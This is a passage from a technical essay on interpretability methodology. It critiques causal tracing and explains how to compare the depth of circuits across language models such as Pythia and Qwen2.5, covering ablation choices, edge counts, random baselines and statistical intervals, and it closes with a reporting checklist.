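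Hase and colleagues also tested other methods, including constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. The last of these is the closest match to causal tracing. Across these tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, so most of them left more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main finding also held for paraphrased prompts, another dataset, and GPT-2 XL.

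One defense of causal tracing is that it was never meant to find the best place for an edit. Restoration identifies where the existing fact passes through the model, while an edit must be made where a new signal can override that fact. Hase and colleagues largely accept this distinction. They still consider tracing useful for understanding the model, and credit it with drawing attention to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, where edits do work better on average than at other tokens.

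They propose that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. This surprised them because earlier work suggested that rearranging a transformer's layers would badly damage it. Lad and colleagues later found that neighbouring middle layers can usually swap places, which makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't test how the model stores facts. That finding also doesn't explain why edits can work ten or more layers away from where tracing locates the fact.

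The distinction also weakens an argument in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, which cites knowledge-editing research to support its claim that knowledge is in the lower layers. If an edit at layer 6 can override a fact that tracing locates at layer 18, the edit's success is not evidence that the model originally stored the fact at layer 6.

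## What must be matched when comparing depth across models

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed attention heads one after another from three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models. On the Mary-and-John task, the head whose removal did the most harm was in layer 8 of the smallest Pythia model, layer 12 of the middle one and layer 16 of the largest. In Qwen2.5, it was in layer 23 of the smallest model and in layer 0, the first layer, of the other two. The two families seem to do the same task in very different layers, but they differ in so many other ways that we may learn little about the task from this result.

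The other two tasks were continuing a repeated random sequence (after "A B … A", the next token should be B) and recalling facts. The last three columns show how many heads Venkatesh had to remove to cause 80% of the possible damage, using only facts that every model in the family knew.

| Model | Layers | Top head for names | Relative depth | Names | Sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
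| Pythia-160M | 12 | Layer 8 | 0.73 | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | Layer 12 | 0.52 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | Layer 16 | 0.52 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | Layer 23 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | Layer 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layer 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the small numbers for Qwen to grouped-query attention. In Qwen2.5, several query heads share one set of keys and values, whereas each head in Pythia has its own. The 7B model has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values per layer, so seven heads share each set. On this account, sharing forces the computation through a few bottlenecks, and attention type is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than model size.

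### What one removal takes out

A "head" may not be the same thing in Qwen and Pythia. Venkatesh's explanation implies that each removal in Qwen disables a whole shared set of six or seven query heads. The top heads listed for facts are consistent with this, since they are numbers 7, 6 and 0, each the first in its group. On names, one removal in Qwen would then disable more heads than the two to five removed from Pythia. On repeated sequences, the removals would disable as many as 14, 36 and 42 query heads in the three Qwen models, compared with 22 and 28 in Pythia. By this count, Qwen's circuits aren't clearly more concentrated than Pythia's on either task.

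A large gap remains on facts, but the prompts for that task differed. The Pythia models completed plain sentences, while the Qwen models answered questions. The shared lists also differed in size, with 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen.

Damaging layer 0 may also harm the model's predictions in general. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in all the models they tested. In the two larger Qwen models, layer 0 ranked highest for both names and facts, as we would expect if its removal harmed everything. General harm would also explain why the top head stayed the same for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh interprets as a sign of stable circuits. Removing a random head from a middle layer did no damage, but this control shows only that some heads are dispensable. A better control would measure how much the layer-0 removal harms predictions on ordinary text.

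After the removal, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored the wrong name, "John", about one logit higher than the correct name. This looks like a specific effect, but a badly damaged model might also score "John" higher because it occurs twice in the prompt.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) faced a similar problem in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They studied a 48-layer Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, and found that ablating layer 0 or layer 39 did the most harm. To test what these layers do, they corrupted the information that each layer passes between tokens and restored it one layer at a time, most helpful first, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them. The model needs layer 0, but mostly to process each token separately. The same test on Qwen's attention layers would show whether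 its layer 0 moves information about names between tokens.

Grouped-query attention can't explain the change in depth within Qwen2.5 either. All three models use it, and the two smaller ones both have two shared sets per layer, yet one has its top head in the last layer and the other in the first. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

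### Algorithm, component or depth

Two models can use the same algorithm at different depths. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. For the Mary-and-John task, they measured the share of each circuit step that depends on the expected kind of head. This share was generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and it stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

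Successor heads promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the main successor head was head 9 in layer 5. Late in training it lost this role, and around the same time head 0 in layer 11 took on more of it. A depth profile could show this as a move from the middle of the network to the last layer, although the model still had a head for the same job.

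Tigges and colleagues studied four simple tasks and checked the algorithm on only one. All their models are from the Pythia family and were trained on the same data, so agreement among them doesn't show that Qwen uses the same algorithm. The study also didn't compare depth.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) examines the depth of task information rather than of circuits. Yan et al. gave 12 pretrained models from seven families lists of examples from which to infer a task, such as English words with their French translations. At each layer, they measured what share of the residual stream lies in the few directions that distinguish the tasks. This share peaked in a middle band of layers in every model except Gemma-3-4B.

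Their evidence from pretrained models is observational, because they intervened on these directions only in small transformers trained on synthetic data. The middle band also may not hold for every kind of task, since they used layer 6 of 32 for an experiment on personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Three of these studies include Qwen2.5-7B, and they give three different layers for it:

| Study | What it locates | Layer | Relative depth |
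|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | The head that names depend on most | 0 | 0 |
| Kong and colleagues | The centre of the 1,000 strongest edges for names | 17.5 | 0.65 |
| Yan and colleagues | A layer where directions for word tasks stand out | 20 | 0.74 |

The first two rows concern the same model and task. Changing the method can move the answer by 17 layers within one model, so a difference of that size between two models means little unless both were measured with the same method.

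### Relative depth and its limits

Relative depth corrects for the number of layers. As Pythia models get larger, their top heads have higher layer numbers, which Venkatesh describes as moving deeper, but the heads' relative depth falls from 0.73 to 0.52 and then stays there.

Dividing a layer's number by the last layer's number assumes that every step of the computation takes proportionally more layers in a deeper model. Some steps may instead take a fixed number of layers. If assembling words from their pieces always ended in layer 3, its relative depth would be 0.27 in a 12-layer model and 0.06 in a 48-layer one. Both the layer number and the relative depth are therefore worth reporting.

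Evidence from probes on whether relative depth stays constant is mixed.

- *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested 16 models. In most of them, the signal peaked in the middle or upper middle of the network, at a broadly similar relative depth whatever the model's size.
- *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examined a task about family relations. The depth at which the relations became readable was consistent within model families but varied between them.
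- *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used probes to tell test prompts from ordinary use. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was at a relative depth of 0.96 in the 1.5B model and 0.02 in the 14B model.

If a probe scores 0.97 in layer 1 and 0.96 in layer 40, a small measurement error can move its peak almost the length of the network. The peak's location also depends on the readout. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) found that sentence-embedding models had a median peak at a relative depth of 0.08 when the readout averaged the vectors of all tokens, and 0.83 when it used only the last token.

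### Prompts that both models solve

If one model fails on half the prompts, its profile partly describes how it fails. Even among prompts a model gets right, the choice of prompts can have a large effect. Venkatesh had to remove 93 heads from Pythia-6.9B to cause 80% damage on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only four heads to cause the same damage on the 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B knew.

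Comparing models only on prompts they both solve is fairer, but those prompts may represent one model's successes much better than the other's. Kong and colleagues gave Qwen and its diffusion version, Dream, 2,500 Countdown problems. Qwen solved 23.6% of them, Dream solved 47.7%, and both solved 507. The shared problems make up 86% of Qwen's successes but only 43% of Dream's. A second profile for each model, covering every problem it solves, would show whether the excluded successes look different.

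### The same corruption and the same metric

Kong and colleagues also repeated the names task with a harder corruption, which swaps the roles of the two names. Qwen's centre moved from 17.5 to 16.2 and Dream's from 20.4 to 19.1, so the difference between them was 2.9 layers with either corruption. Using one corruption for Qwen and the other for Dream would have given a difference of either 1.6 or 4.2 layers.

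The ablation method must also be matched. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) ranked the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 by how much removing them harmed the names task. The ranking from patching in the corrupted prompt's activations correlated at only 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation, and at 0.83 with the ranking from mean ablation. This may partly explain why Venkatesh, who zeroed values, and Kong and colleagues, who contrasted two prompts, place the names task in such distant layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

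The choice of metric can change how large a difference between models appears, or which layers appear to carry the task. The top head in Qwen2.5-1.5B lowers the logit difference by 1.86, about eight times the 0.23 for the top head in Pythia-1.4B. As a share of each model's starting preference for the right name, the drops are 136% and 57%, a ratio of only 2.4, because Qwen's starting preference was much stronger.

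*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) lists the contents of two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2, one found with ordinary EAP-IG and the other with a version that uses KL divergence. The first circuit has 27 heads and the second has 31, with 25 in common. The average layer of the heads is 7.1 in the first and 7.8 in the second, a small shift that comes from the metric alone.

### Equal count, equal share or equal faithfulness

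Circuit size is the hardest setting to match, because there are three reasonable ways to do it. The simplest is to keep the same number of edges in both models, as Kong and colleagues did. This prevents a difference in size from distorting the overlap between two circuits, but the same number can be a very different share of each model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* gives a count for a model with L layers and H heads per layer:

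edges = (3/2)·L(L − 1)·H² + 2L(L + 1)·H + L(L + 1)/2 + L(H + 1) + 1

The first term counts edges between heads, with three inputs per head. The second counts edges between heads and either MLP blocks or the embedding. The third counts edges among MLP blocks and the embedding, and the rest count edges to the output. For L = H = 28, the sum is 889,056 + 45,472 + 406 + 813 = 935,747.

| | 28 layers, 28 heads each | 32 layers, 32 heads each |
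|---|---|---|
| All edges | 935,747 | 1,592,881 |
| Share that 1,000 edges make up | 0.107% | 0.063% |
| Edges needed for a share of 0.107% | 1,000 | 1,702 |

The total number of edges also depends on how researchers define the graph. A 28-layer model with 28 query heads and four shared sets of keys and values per layer has only 408,227 edges if they count each shared set once rather than once per query head, so 1,000 edges are 0.24% of the total. The total is much larger if they give every token position its own edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 25.7 million edges for Llama-3-8B on one version of the names task, so 1,000 edges would be 0.004%.

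Keeping the same share of edges in each model adjusts for the size of the graph, but assumes that a task needs the same fraction of every model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with 30.9% of the edges in Pythia-70m and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b. The share didn't fall steadily with model size, since it was 4.4% in Pythia-410m and 9.1% in Pythia-1b. At an equal share, one model's circuit could contain everything the task needs while another's contained only part of it.

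The third option is to make both circuits equally faithful. Tigges and colleagues searched each model for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. This is the most meaningful match for a claim about where two models do a task, because both circuits then do the task about equally well. The circuits can still differ in size, and larger circuits tend to spread over more layers. The threshold matters too. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuit sizes in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, and finds that the result depends on the faithfulness required.

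Different circuits can also be equally faithful. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports 20 circuits for one grammar task, each with 650 to 925 edges and an accuracy of about 95% to 98%. Only 37 edges were in all 20, although the circuits could still have similar depth profiles.

No single way of matching is sufficient, so it is safest to compute the depth difference under all three. If one model's circuit is earlier every time, circuit size probably doesn't explain the difference. If the order changes, the result reflects circuit size as much as depth.

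### The depth of randomly chosen edges

A centre of gravity in the middle of the network might mean that the model performs the task there, or that the selected edges are not concentrated at any depth. A baseline of randomly selected edges shows what centre of gravity to expect in the second case.

A small model with component A in layer 0, B in layer 1 and C in layer 2 has five nodes, counting the embedding and the output. Each node has an edge to every later node, which makes ten edges.

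| Component | Edges in | Edges out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (layer 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B (layer 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C (layer 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If a researcher draws three of the ten edges at random, each edge has a 3/10 chance of being drawn. Each component has four edges, so the expected number drawn per component is 4 × 3/10 = 1.2. The expected profile is therefore flat, with its centre at layer 1. The expected profile is also flat for a large transformer whose layers all have the same make-up, because moving up one layer adds as many incoming edges as it removes outgoing ones.

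Random circuits also vary in depth. In a 28-layer model, the midpoint of a random edge has a standard deviation of about 5.6 layers, so the centre of 1,000 equally weighted random edges would be 13.5 ± 0.35. Qwen's centre of 17.5 on names is well outside this range. Its centre of 13.7 on infilling is inside it, so the centre alone can't distinguish the infilling circuit from a random one. The range is wider if a few edges carry most of the attribution. With the weight spread evenly over 50 edges, it would be about ±1.6 layers.

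Apparent differences between models of different sizes can also come from the number of layers alone. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, edges that skip at least one layer made up 62.2% of circuits in Pythia-70m, which has six layers, and 88.7% in Pythia-410m, which has 24. In a baseline that draws edges between different layers at random, 67% skip a layer in a six-layer model and 92% in a 24-layer one, so the greater number of layers is enough to account for the rise.

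The random edges have to go through the same search and pruning as the real ones. In the small model, 93 of the 120 possible sets of three edges contain no complete path through any component, so pruning would leave no components to plot. A fair baseline starts with enough random edges that the circuits left after pruning are the same size as the real ones.

Random edges are also useful for checking faithfulness. *Query Circuits* (2025) searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for circuits specific to single astronomy questions. On average, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the model, to do better than random selection. A depth profile from a smaller circuit would describe edges that reproduce the model's answer no better than random ones.

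*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for types of edge. Edges between two attention heads make up 95.7% of the full graph of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only about 80% of the strongest 5% of edges. The method therefore selects fewer of these edges than chance would, although the 80% alone would suggest that it favours them. Depth profiles also need to be compared with chance. If a circuit contains nearly every MLP block, as in the circuits Li and Subramani found in Gemma, its profile would be almost the same as a random one.

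### Curves and differences

Suppose one model's centre is at a relative depth of 0.5 and another's is at 0.4. Every component could lie 0.1 earlier in the second model, or a tenth of the total attribution could have moved from the last layer to the first. The cumulative curves differ between these cases. In the first, the whole curve shifts left, and in the second, it is a tenth higher from the first layer until the last.

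The difference between the two centres is the signed area between the curves, so if the curves cross, the positive and negative parts offset each other. For example, if one model has all its attribution at a relative depth of 0.5 and another has half at 0.1 and half at 0.9, their centres are the same, but the total area between the curves (the Wasserstein distance) is 0.4. Reporting both numbers shows how much the difference in centres understates the difference between the curves.

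A comparison should also give an interval for the difference between the models' centres, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the models differ. For example, two models might have centres of 0.50 and 0.55, each with an interval of ±0.04. If the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is 0.05 ± 0.057, which includes zero. But if both models use the same prompts, a prompt that moves one centre may move the other in the same direction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval narrows to 0.05 ± 0.025 and excludes zero.

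Kong and colleagues report such paired intervals. On the names task, the diffusion model's centre is 2.9 layers later in the Qwen pair (2.4 to 3.5) and 1.6 layers later in the LLaMA pair (1.0 to 2.1). They correctly summarise this task as showing no shift toward early layers, but this omits the small shift toward later layers in both pairs. Pairing hardly narrowed the interval for Qwen and Dream, which is about ±0.55, compared with about ±0.57 if the errors were independent. Because the intervals come from a bootstrap over prompts, they don't cover new templates or corruptions.

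### A reporting checklist

A comparison of depth between two models should report:

- the number of layers, heads and shared key–value sets in each model, and any differences in training that the design can't separate;
- depth as both a layer number and a relative depth, with the rule for counting the embedding and the output;
- what one "component" or "edge" includes, and whether it is the same in both models;
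- the prompt format, the number of prompts both models solve, and the share of each model's successes that these make up;
- the corruption, type of ablation, metric and token positions, identical for both models, with results for at least one other corruption;
- each circuit's edge count, share of the graph and faithfulness, and whether the depth difference keeps its direction when each of these is matched;
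- the profile of random edges after the same search and pruning;
- both cumulative curves, and an interval for the difference between the centres;
- how much removing the selected components harms an unrelated task.
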